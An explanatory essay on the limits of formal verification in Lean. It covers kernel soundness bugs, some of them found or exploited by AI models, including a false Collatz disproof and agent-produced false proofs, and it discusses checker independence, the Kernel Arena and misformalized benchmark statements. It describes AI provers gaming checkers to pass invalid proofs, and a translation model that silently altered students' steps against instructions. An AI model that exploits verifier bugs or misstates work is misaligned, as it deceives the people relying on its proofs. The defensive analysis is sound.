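The person who runs Comparator must trust the Challenge file's imports and the project's build settings. The Solution must not have been compiled on the same machine beforehand, because its code could have rewritten the Challenge, and Comparator would then check the wrong theorem. The sandbox must also work, so the trusted base includes the operating system and the hardware. The recommended command includes an extra restriction to guard against a known weakness in landrun that Linux 7.1 is due to fix.

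A faulty export of the Solution is less dangerous, because the exported file must still match the Challenge and pass the kernel. A mistake there should therefore lead to a rejection, as bad hints from DRAT-trim do.

The remaining assumption concerns the kernel. According to Comparator's documentation, turning on nanoda weakens this assumption from "the Lean kernel is correct" to "the Lean kernel or nanoda is correct". This is an improvement, but it does not help if both accept the same invalid proof.

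Users who rely on the blue check marks have to trust more of Lean than its kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The flaw that allowed this was in a low-level function for cutting up strings, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The security company found it with GPT-5.6 while experimenting with a new way to review code, and stresses that it was not a soundness bug in the kernel.

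### The false disproof

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture in nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a repository with a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry` but exploited a bug in the kernel. Kumar co-authored Candle, a verified checker. According to the essay by Max and Thomas, he used the false disproof to publicise the launch of his company, which uses Candle.

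Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the repository to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Any statement can be proved from `False` in Lean's logic, so the same bug could also have been used to "prove" the conjecture. The developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day. These details come from a postmortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

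The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. The definition of such a type uses the type being defined inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel did not check some of the parameters in these definitions, so it could accept a malformed one. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, does check them, but Kumar's repository bypassed that check by sending the definition directly to the kernel.

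Comparator's other conditions could not make up for this, because the malformed definition survives the export, and a proof that uses it can match the Challenge and need no extra axiom. Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) confirm that the bug was exploitable even through Comparator. Isolation had been enough to protect Comparator from another kernel bug less than a week earlier, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), that exploit did not affect Comparator because it had to run in the same process as the kernel.

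Nanoda made the check that the official kernel left out, but a week-old version of it also accepted the disproof. That version had an unrelated bug and failed to verify one of the names in a different kind of expression. Since the official kernel never checked the crucial part of the proof, that part could contain whatever the old nanoda would accept. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug, so a user with the latest nanoda would have been safe from this proof.

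Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggests another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

The bug also affected lean4lean, a third checker. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) presents it as the first complete alternative to the reference kernel for Lean 4. Carneiro wrote it in Lean so that he could prove theorems about the code. He has proved parts of the kernel correct, and this work has already exposed one soundness bug. But lean4lean's treatment of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's code, so it lacked the same check. Nested inductive types are also among the last areas its verification has yet to cover.

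### More bugs in August

The Collatz episode prompted a wider search. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026), released on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel and related code. The developers classify five of them as fixes for soundness problems, including the two July bugs. Two of these five problems affected people who used Comparator without also switching on an external checker such as nanoda.

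Version 4.33.1 followed eleven days later with more fixes. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used the company's internal models to find a flaw in how the kernel cached which expressions it had found equal. The result of one comparison could depend on earlier ones. An OpenAI agent then used the flaw to produce two false proofs, and nanoda rejected both. But nanoda accepted a false proof based on another bug, in the test for whether an expression is a proposition. According to Lean's notes for 4.33.1 (2026), the developers believe that lean4lean does not have this bug. The official kernel also contained a second copy of the faulty test, which needed its own fix.

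Some of the faults were in software underneath the kernel. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory, and an attacker could use the corruption to prove `False`. Nanoda does not run on Lean's runtime, so the overflow did not affect it. Old versions of GMP, the library Lean uses for large whole numbers, could also return wrong results in rare cases.

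| Source of the false proof | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters (July) | accepted | week-old version accepted | affected |
| Test for propositions (August) | accepted | accepted | believed unaffected |
| Remembered comparisons (August) | accepted | rejected | not reported |
| Memory corruption (August) | vulnerable | unaffected | not reported |

AI models have helped to find such bugs outside Lean too. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 helped to uncover bugs in the kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

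### What independence buys

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts an invalid proof with probability p. If their failures are independent, both accept it with probability p². With p = 1/1,000, the second checker reduces the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million.

Even a modest correlation removes most of this benefit. If ρ is the correlation between the two failures, the probability that both checkers fail is

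p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 1/1,000 and ρ = 0.1, this is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if the checkers were independent. For a bug that one checker has copied from the other, ρ is 1 and the probability is p. Lean4lean therefore could not protect against the Collatz bug, even though it has a different author and is written in a different language.

Repeated attempts also weaken the protection, and reinforcement learning can involve a very large number of them. If a model submitted a million invalid proofs, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of passing both checkers, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

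These calculations assume that invalid proofs are random draws, but an adversary searches for an invalid proof that both checkers accept. Kumar's proof shows that the two bugs do not have to be related. An attacker can find one bug in each checker and then try to trigger both in the same file, so the work is closer to the sum of two searches than to their product. Bugs cannot always be combined this way, but these could be because the official kernel left part of the proof unexamined, and that part could contain the expression that nanoda mishandled.

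A second checker still helped, because the attacker needed two bugs instead of one and the combination stopped working as soon as users updated nanoda. But p² describes accidental errors much better than deliberate attacks, and without evidence on how often checkers fail together, nobody can reliably estimate the risk of either.

### The Kernel Arena

Lean Kernel Arena provides some evidence by running many checkers on the same export files. The round that includes Lean 4.35.0 has 36 checkers and 247 tests with a known correct verdict, 97 of them invalid proofs and 150 valid. Other tests cover corner cases where either verdict is acceptable.

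Many of the invalid proofs target a particular kernel mistake. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's test "nat-rec-rules" supplies a wrong computation rule for the natural numbers. A correct kernel derives the rule itself and detects the difference, but a faulty one might compare the supplied rule with itself and accept a proof of `False`.

The ranking puts soundness before completeness. It sorts checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and only then by speed. A checker may decline a test that needs a feature it lacks, and a crash or timeout counts as declining. Five of the results show the range:

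| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | 97 | 150 | 33.7 min |
| nano-lean | 97 | 150 | 1.05 min |
| nanoda | 97 | 148 (declined 2) | 16.0 min |
| lean4lean | 97 | 143 (rejected 7) | 40.3 min |
| nanoclo-fortran | 91 (accepted 6) | 148 (declined 2) | did not finish |

Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. The Arena calculates the times from instruction counts. Eleven checkers gave the correct verdict on all 247 tests, while nine accepted at least one invalid proof. Requiring several checkers to agree can also block valid proofs, because lean4lean would block seven that the official kernel accepts.

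A perfect score shows that a checker avoids the mistakes in the test suite, but it may still have a soundness bug that nobody has written a test for. Nanoda's score is also harder to interpret because, according to Lean Kernel Arena's page on nanoda, its setup does not distinguish a rejected proof from other kinds of failure, so a crash on an invalid proof can look like a correct rejection.

The Arena's 36 entries are not all independent. The checker kefir appears twice, once as an ordinary program and once compiled for web browsers, from the same version of the code. Forks also share code. According to their Lean Kernel Arena pages, the experimental checker sonanoda began as a fork of nanoda, while kiota, another Rust checker, was written from scratch and is "Not a nanoda fork".

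### More kernels or a smaller one

In the postmortem that skybrian quotes, de Moura argues that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false Collatz disproof needed a different bug in each of two implementations. He adds that users must keep both up to date. According to a slide presentation from Lean (2026), disagreement between kernels more generally exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. After the July bug, the Lean FRO promised to invest in more independent implementations and more testing.

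Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, makes the case for a smaller kernel in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic. He mentions that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but mistakes outside the kernel cannot turn a false statement into a theorem. Isabelle's most widely used logic, for example, does not build inductive types into its kernel. When a user defines one, a separate program constructs it from simpler notions and proves its induction rule, and the kernel checks those proofs. If that program mishandled a nested type, the construction would probably fail rather than produce a proof of `False`.

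The record of Lean's bugs gives this argument some support. Four of the twelve changes listed for version 4.33.0, including the Collatz fix, concern inductive types. Each additional kernel would have to implement the same complicated rules, and the kernels' authors might misunderstand the same ones. A smaller kernel would remove the need to trust the code for these rules. But it would still be a single program, and the faults in Lean's runtime and GMP would have been just as serious with a kernel of 500 lines as with one of 5,000.

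The two approaches can be combined. Breitner's lean-inductive-models takes a step towards translating Lean's inductive types into simpler definitions, which a kernel for a simpler logic could check. It caught both false proofs that the OpenAI agent produced in August. The Arena lists a checker named ind-models, apparently the same project, which gave the correct result on all 247 tests and took only 7% longer than the official kernel on Mathlib.

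Max and Thomas disagree about whether such defences will be enough, and have bet $256 on it. Max wins if, within a year of their essay, an AI-generated Lean proof passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and the flaw in it still takes at least 48 hours to discover. He expects models to get better at cheating faster than people get better at noticing. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but he thinks experts will spot the flawed proofs quickly, because exploits tend to be brittle and the exported proof can be inspected safely in many ways. For example, writing the malformed Collatz definition back out as ordinary source code immediately produces an error.

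Thomas admits that his analysis gives little information about another kind of flaw that also counts for the bet, where a theorem in the trusted file differs subtly from the one its author meant to state.

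## Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Comparator takes the theorem in the Challenge file as given. If the person or model that wrote the theorem mistranslated the question, a submission can pass every check and still prove the wrong statement, as with the misread digit in the gcd example.

### Vacuous statements

One such mistake is to assume something impossible. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give the example of a theorem about an integer x that assumes both x < 0 and x > 0. With an arbitrary conclusion filled in, it could look like this:

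```
theorem broken (x : ℤ) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : x > 0) : x = 91 := by
  omega
```

The tactic `omega`, which handles simple arithmetic, combines the two assumptions into 0 < x < 0. This is false, and any conclusion follows from a falsehood. The same one-word proof would work for x ≠ 91. No value of x can refute either theorem, since a counterexample would have to satisfy both assumptions. Such a statement is vacuous, meaning it is true only because its assumptions can never all hold.

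One can show that a theorem is vacuous by replacing its conclusion with `False` and proving the result. An example that meets all the assumptions is a small certificate that the theorem is not vacuous. If the second assumption were x > −5, for instance, x = −1 would be such an example. If one finds neither a proof nor an example, the question stays open.

In practice, contradictory assumptions are rarely obvious. An earlier version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean, included a problem about an infinite repeating word with minimal period N. The Lean version expressed "minimal" by assuming that no natural number smaller than N is a period of the word. But zero is a natural number in Lean, and it counts as a period of every word because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and a model could prove the theorem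 without any combinatorics. The fix is to exclude only periods strictly between 0 and N.

### Subtraction that stops at zero

Other errors come from Lean's conventions. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, even where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the real square root of a negative number. Natural numbers cannot be negative, so 2 − 3 is also 0.

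One problem in the FormalMath benchmark defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The correct answer is that M is a proper subset of N. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, choosing b = a + 2 gives every member of M, and b = 2 gives 1, which is not in M. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout and subtracts 4b before adding 5:

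| b | b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | in Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

The two columns agree from b = 4 onwards, but Lean's N lacks 1 and 2. It is now {5, 10, 17, …}, while M is still {2, 5, 10, 17, …}. N is therefore a proper subset of M, the reverse of the original relationship, so the formal theorem is false and no prover can prove it.

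Division can cause the same trouble. One problem asks for the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9, and the answer is 5. The Lean version uses whole-number division, so 1/2 is 0 and n/9 stays at 0 until n reaches 9, which makes the correct answer 9.

*OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, argues that they carry a relatively low risk of mistranslation because they mostly involve integers and elementary operations rather than long chains of definitions. The comparison seems right, but the set N was also built from integers and elementary operations.

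### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues took these examples from an audit of five benchmarks for AI provers. Several of the benchmarks have more than one version, so the audit covered 13 versions.

| Benchmark | Problems | Content | Certified findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | Olympiad to undergraduate | 141 |
| miniF2F | 488 | Olympiad level | 0 to 13, depending on the version |
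| ProofNet | 371 | undergraduate textbooks | 5 (1 in a corrected version) |
| ProverBench | 325 | mostly textbooks and tutorials | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | combinatorics | 1 |

The checkers are Lean programs that examine the statements without needing proofs. One searches for counterexamples by trying concrete values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. Another checks whether a statement is vacuous by trying to prove that its assumptions contradict each other. A third reports any axiom declared in the file.

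Most of the other checkers look for operations that are safe only under some condition. When one of them finds a − b in the natural numbers, it tries to prove b ≤ a from the theorem's assumptions, and when it finds a division, it tries to prove that the divisor is not zero. If the attempt fails, it issues a warning. A warning is weaker evidence than a counterexample, because the condition may hold even if the checker's simple tactics cannot prove it.

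The checkers produced 4,833 findings on 10,318 problems. One problem can trigger several warnings, and the total counts copies separately. For example, two versions of miniF2F contain the same formal statements divided into different test sets, and each contributes the same 74 findings. The total therefore does not mean that almost half the problems are faulty.

For 398 of the findings, the audit claims a mechanical certificate that the problem is defective. Half of these are axioms in ProverBench. An axiom in a benchmark file is a fault because a prover can cite it instead of proving anything, but the axiom may still be true. One example in the audit states that −1 < −a/(1 + a) whenever −1 < a. This is true, since adding 1 to the right-hand side gives 1/(1 + a), which is positive. So for this half, the certificate shows only that the file contains an axiom, not that the problem is unprovable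 or vacuous. FormalMath has no such axioms, and its 141 certified findings amount to about 2.5 per 100 problems.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 of the warnings by hand and judged 42 of them (76%) to be real problems. All 55 came from ProverBench, so the proportion could differ elsewhere. They also tried four language models as filters for false alarms. The best was right 83% of the time, not much better than treating every warning as real. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, as its main table lists 81 division warnings for ProverBench but the filtering experiment begins with 187.

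The checkers cannot detect that part of a question is missing. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal. A common miniF2F version asks only for the inequality. This version looks fine on its own, so finding the omission requires comparing it with the English. The audit used language models for this comparison, and they caught most errors but raised many false alarms.

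Human auditors can be wrong here too. The audit criticises a ProofNet exercise for omitting the assumption that a vector space V is finite-dimensional, which it calls necessary. The exercise is to show that V has a subspace U that meets the null space of a linear map T only at zero and has the same image under T as V. The Lean statement is more general than the textbook's, but it is still true. Any complement of the null space works as U, and every subspace of a vector space has a complement by the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms.

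### The effect on scores

Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified faults, corrected them, and ran two provers on both versions. The original statements were unprovable, so both provers scored zero. On the corrected versions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B two. Unprovable problems therefore lower a benchmark score.

Formal statements that are weaker than intended raise a prover's pass rate. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested provers on a version of ProofNet in which people had repaired such statements, the pass rates fell. Errors that raise the pass rate can partly cancel errors that lower it within one benchmark, which makes the overall score hard to interpret.

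Twenty problems are too few to estimate the error in any published score, but for FormalMath we can estimate the effect of the statements that the checkers refuted. The checkers reported 55 counterexamples. If a prover solved 15% of the affected problems after repair, the rate DeepSeek's prover achieved in the experiment, its score would rise by about 0.15 percentage points. Faults that the checkers cannot certify could have a larger effect.

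### Erdős problem 124

Open problems lack the known answer that gives most benchmark problems some protection against a wrong statement. Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. AI systems have been attempting them in Lean.

In November 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a version of Erdős problem 124 by itself. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on Lean's chat server, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the formal statement was correct.

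The problem concerns sums of powers of several bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, with each power of each base used at most once. It asks whether every sufficiently large number is such a sum when the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to 1. Erdős posed two versions. In the easier one, the sums may also use each base's zeroth power, which is 1. In the harder one, the sums may use only powers with exponents above some chosen value, and the bases must have no common factor.

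Aristotle proved the easier version, which has a short solution. In order, the powers for 3, 4 and 7 are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Each is at most one more than the sum of all the earlier ones, so if the earlier powers can make every total up to S, adding the next power extends the range without leaving a gap. The condition on the fractions guarantees that each power p is small enough, because the powers of d smaller than p add up to at least (p − 1)/(d − 1), and over all the bases this comes to at least p − 1.

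Without the ones, the list begins with 3, and the argument fails because its terms cannot make 1 or 2. Bloom wrote in the thread that Aristotle's solution did not appear to resolve this harder version, which comes from the original 1996 paper. The easier version appeared in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997, and Bloom speculated that Erdős might have misstated the problem there.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the episode a misformalization, but Bloom considered the Lean statement a correct version of a question that Erdős asked in at least one source. If Bloom is right, the Lean statement matched its source, but the source may not have matched what Erdős meant.

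### Erdős problem 728

Problem 728 is about how large the gap k = a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·k!. For n = 10, a = 7 and b = 5, the gap is 2, and 10!·2! is 12 times 7!·5!. The interesting question is whether the gap can exceed a multiple of log n for infinitely many n.

Without further conditions, the answer is trivial. If b = n, then k = a and both products equal a!·n!, so the divisibility always holds and the gap can be arbitrarily large. A system could have proved this in Lean within minutes and claimed to have solved an open problem.

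Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, explains that one way to exclude such solutions is to require a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n for some fixed ε > 0. This rules out b = n. The theorem that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle proved in January 2026, with Kevin Barreto operating them, includes that condition. It states that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, there are infinitely many triples (a, b, n) with a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n, the required divisibility, and

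C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n.

The upper limit on the gap is a second safeguard, because the gap in the trivial family is a, which is at least εn and therefore much larger than C₂ log n for large n.

The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so a and b are both very close to n/2, well inside the permitted range. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on another loophole at the edges of that range. Sothanaphan also translated the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics so readers could judge the theorem without knowing Lean.

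### Erdős problem 741

An ambiguous word can be formalized in several ways that lead to different answers. In part (i) of problem 741, A is a set of whole numbers, and the sums of two members of A have positive density. The question is whether A can always be split into two parts that each have the same property.

The density of a set of positive integers is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set. Some sets have no density because this share never settles. For example, about 56% of the numbers up to 1,999 begin with the digit 1, but only 11% of those up to 9,999 do, and the share keeps swinging between these levels. The upper density of the set of numbers beginning with 1, which is the highest level to which the share keeps returning, is 5/9. Its lower density, the lowest such level, is 1/9.

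Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report what a proof-search agent built by Tsoukalas and colleagues found for each reading:

| Meaning of "density" | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact density | disproved |
| Upper density | proved |
| Lower density | still open |

The results do not conflict. The exact reading has a stronger assumption about A but also a stronger conclusion, since the share for each of the two parts has to converge. A counterexample to the exact reading also satisfies the assumption of the upper one, so it can be split into two parts with positive upper density, but in any such split the share for at least one part does not converge.

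Bloom's website now marks the problem as solved. The agent had attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, which belong to seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. For their own benchmark of 68 open problems, Bloom chose one reading of each ambiguous question, usually the hardest, before any model attempted it. He also reviewed every statement that a model had translated into Lean for the benchmark.

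### How often a correct proof misses the question

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give a rough measure of how often correct answers miss the intended question. They ran a mathematics agent on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site still listed as open. Human mathematicians graded 200 of its answers, written in ordinary mathematical language, as right or wrong. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of these addressed the question Erdős intended.

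A perfect proof checker, given the agent's interpretation of each problem, would have accepted all 63 proofs, but only 21% of them would have been useful. The 21% figure may not carry over to Lean, because the agent did not know the definitions that Bloom's site uses and often chose a different valid meaning for a technical term. A fixed Lean statement takes that choice away from the solver, but whoever writes the statement can make the same mistake.

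Some errors predated the website. The site had accurately copied problem 75 from a paper by Erdős, but his formulation there was flawed. The agent solved that version correctly, and outside experts had to point out that Erdős had meant something else.

### A proved library that still crashed

The same problem arises in software, where a specification may leave out something users need. Kim Morrison, a core developer at the Lean FRO, built the compression library lean-zip in about 660 sessions with Claude Code between February and April 2026, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). In a March talk, *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

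One of the library's main theorems states that, for any data shorter than 2³⁰ bytes (one gibibyte),

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

This is a strong guarantee about one property. It would also hold for a library whose two functions returned their input unchanged. It also does not cover files that the library's own compressor did not produce, including malicious ones.

The essay *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes having a Claude agent look for faults in a verified program. The theorems and documentation were removed so that the agent would not know the code was verified. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it fails. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside what the proofs cover.

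The first was in the library itself, in the code that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. An archive's header gives the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program. An attacker could use such a file to make the program unavailable to others (a denial of service).

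The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. The sum is a 64-bit integer, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, it wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them, overwriting other memory. A crafted ZIP file could trigger this bug too.

The archive reader needs a specification, such as a guarantee that it never requests more memory than the file warrants. But a better specification would not have prevented the runtime bug, because Lean's proofs assume that the runtime works. Slides from Lean show that by June the main theorem had gained an explicit limit on the size of the decompressed output. It still covers compressing and decompressing data, not reading an archive's header.

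### Assumptions from the literature

In research mathematics, the assumptions can be entire theorems. On 5 October 2026, Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues announced a proof in *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56*. It concerns positive quaternionic Kähler manifolds, a class of curved spaces whose dimension is a multiple of four. The only known complete examples are the highly symmetric Wolf spaces, and the conjecture is that there are no others. Earlier work had settled it up to dimension 16.

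They also produced a partial formalization of about 240,000 lines of Lean. Mathlib lacks much of the geometry they needed, so the formal theorem assumes results from published papers, 16 of them for dimensions up to 48 and 17 for dimensions 52 and 56. In outline, the theorem is that if these results hold, every space of this kind in the given dimension is symmetric.

The theorem takes the published results as hypotheses rather than axioms, so an axiom check lists only Lean's three standard axioms, even though the proof also depends on those results. If one of the hypotheses is false as written in Lean, the theorem is as vacuous as the one that assumes x < 0 and x > 0. The axiom check would not reveal this, so a reader has to examine the hypotheses.

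At an early stage, the formalization had 48 hypotheses. Daura Serrano and colleagues had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to break the formalization, either by refuting a hypothesis or by proving the conjecture in dimension 60, which they believed was out of reach. The second goal tests for vacuity, since contradictory hypotheses would make every case provable, including that one.

The agent did not prove the conjecture in dimension 60, but it found that two of the 48 hypotheses were wrong. One faithfully translated a published claim that was itself false, and the other did not match its source. Daura Serrano and colleagues corrected both, and note that it would have been hard to derive a formal contradiction from either. The agent's failure to prove the conjecture is therefore weak evidence that the remaining hypotheses are sound.

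They then removed most of the hypotheses by proving them in Lean. The proofs show that those results are true as formalized, provided the remaining assumptions hold, but not that the formal statements match the ones in the original papers.

Another risk is an error in one of the roughly 500 definitions the project uses in addition to Mathlib's, which could leave the theorem describing different spaces or none at all. GPT-6 Astra reviewed a sample of 50 and marked seven as needing deep review. Daura Serrano and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 of the full set would take significant work to verify, although the rate in the sample would suggest about 70. They had also used the same model extensively in the research, so its review is not fully independent.

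They consider an undetected error in the formalization no more likely than one in their ordinary proof. Such an error would have to be subtle enough for the model to miss and still allow a very large body of normal-looking mathematics to be proved. But they call the evidence against vacuity indirect, because the formalization contains no examples of the spaces it describes. Constructing the Wolf spaces in Lean would supply such examples, and they rank this above proving more of the 17 remaining hypotheses.

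## Testing whether a formal statement matches its source

A formal proof cannot settle whether a Lean statement means the same as its English source, but researchers can test for mismatches and measure how many each test misses.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate the problem with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the real line, compact means closed and bounded.) A faithful Lean version assumes that the set K is compact and not empty and that f is continuous on it, and concludes:

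```
∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

A second version omits the assumption that K is not empty. It is false, since an empty set has no point where f could reach a maximum. A third keeps all the assumptions but swaps the quantifiers:

```
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The swapped version requires only that for each point y there is some point x where f is at least as large as it is at y. This is trivially true, because x can be y itself.

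### Type-checking and provability

All three versions pass Lean's type-checker, which confirms only that an expression is well formed. Type-checking catches an invented function name or a comparison between a number and a set, but not a missing assumption.

Trying to prove the statement is a stricter test. It catches the false version but not the swapped one or vacuous statements. It also rejects faithful statements that are too hard for the prover.

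*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) estimates from a manual audit that only about 43% of formal statements with Lean proofs were faithful to their source problems. Of the 314 proved statements, 73.6% were correct and not trivial, but many of these still did not express the original problem. For a problem whose answer is 129, for example, one statement asserted that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. The 43% estimate is rough because one person audited 45 examples, and only six came from the largest category. All six were faithful, but there would still be a one in twenty chance of that result if the true rate were 61%.

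### The translator that corrects the student

Type-checking can also cause unfaithful translations. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates university students' linear algebra proofs into Lean, one step at a time, and reports the result in English. Experts reviewed the translations from 23 study sessions. They judged the translations unfaithful for 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of the 117 incorrect steps (19%).

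In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns. If A has three rows and two columns, the product AᵀA exists but AA does not, so a statement about AA does not compile in Lean. LeanSide's language model then receives the error message and revises the statement until it compiles. In these cases the model corrected the student's mistake, although it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when that meaning was wrong.

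The overall rate of unfaithful steps, 3.5%, is misleading because the rate is about eleven times higher on incorrect steps than on correct ones, and incorrect steps are the ones a proof checker must find.

*FaithformBench* (2026) proposes a way to detect this behaviour. It takes reasoning steps that are mostly valid, alters them so that most become invalid, and has the system formalize both versions. A faithful system should produce a provable statement for the original step and an unprovable one for the altered step. A system that repairs mistakes, or one that reduces everything to X = X, produces two provable statements. The method needs no reference translations, but it only estimates how often a system fails across a dataset and doesn't determine whether a particular statement is faithful.

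LeanSide also relies on the students to check its translations. It shows them an English version of each Lean step, written by a model that has not seen their proof. Students agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. In 11 revisions, they found a mistake in their own proof by noticing that the system had changed it. They overlooked three unfaithful steps, usually because the system had proved the altered claim and marked the step green. The researchers asked the students about each translation, so people working alone might overlook more.

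### Back-translation and formula 7.13.5

Back-translation tests a formal statement by turning it back into English and comparing the result with the source. Mei and Douglas (2026) use it in *Beyond LLM Judge* to formalize the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One model translates the Lean statement without seeing its comments, which might reveal the intended meaning. A second model compares the English with the DLMF. Separating the two tasks prevents a single model from detecting a discrepancy but not reporting it.

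This procedure failed on formula 7.13.5, which concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral

C(z) = ∫₀ᶻ cos(πt²/2) dt

in the first quadrant of the complex plane, where the real and imaginary parts are both positive. The formula approximates the nth zero, xₙ + iyₙ. As n grows, xₙ approaches √(4n − 1) and yₙ shrinks towards zero. The DLMF arranges the zeros by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version assumed a sequence that contains every zero in the quadrant and has strictly increasing real parts. The model judges called this faithful, and a proof of it compiled.

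No such sequence exists. Whenever x + iy is a zero, so is its mirror image y + ix. Since yₙ becomes arbitrarily small, some of these mirror images have arbitrarily small positive real parts. A sequence with increasing real parts would have to start with the smallest one, which doesn't exist. The assumptions contradict each other, so the theorem is vacuous.

Repairing the Lean version would require both restoring the DLMF's ordering and restricting the sequence to zeros below the diagonal. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so a strictly increasing sequence could not contain both, and the formula does not describe the mirror images. The DLMF leaves this restriction implicit, so even a careful comparison of the two texts might miss it.

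### Numerical and vacuity checks

In response, Mei and Douglas added a check that takes a finished proof, replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder, and compiles the proof again. If it still compiles, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because it derived a contradiction from the assumptions. The check catches formula 7.13.5, but this is not an independent test because the check was built in response to that formula. It works only on finished proofs, and it misses contradictory assumptions if the proof does not use the contradiction.

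Another check evaluates both sides of an equation numerically. The DLMF gives the formula Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π/sin(πs) for every complex s that is not an integer. At s = ½, both sides equal π, so a version with a stray minus sign would fail. But a version restricted to real numbers between 0 and 1 would pass at every point, despite covering far less than the source.

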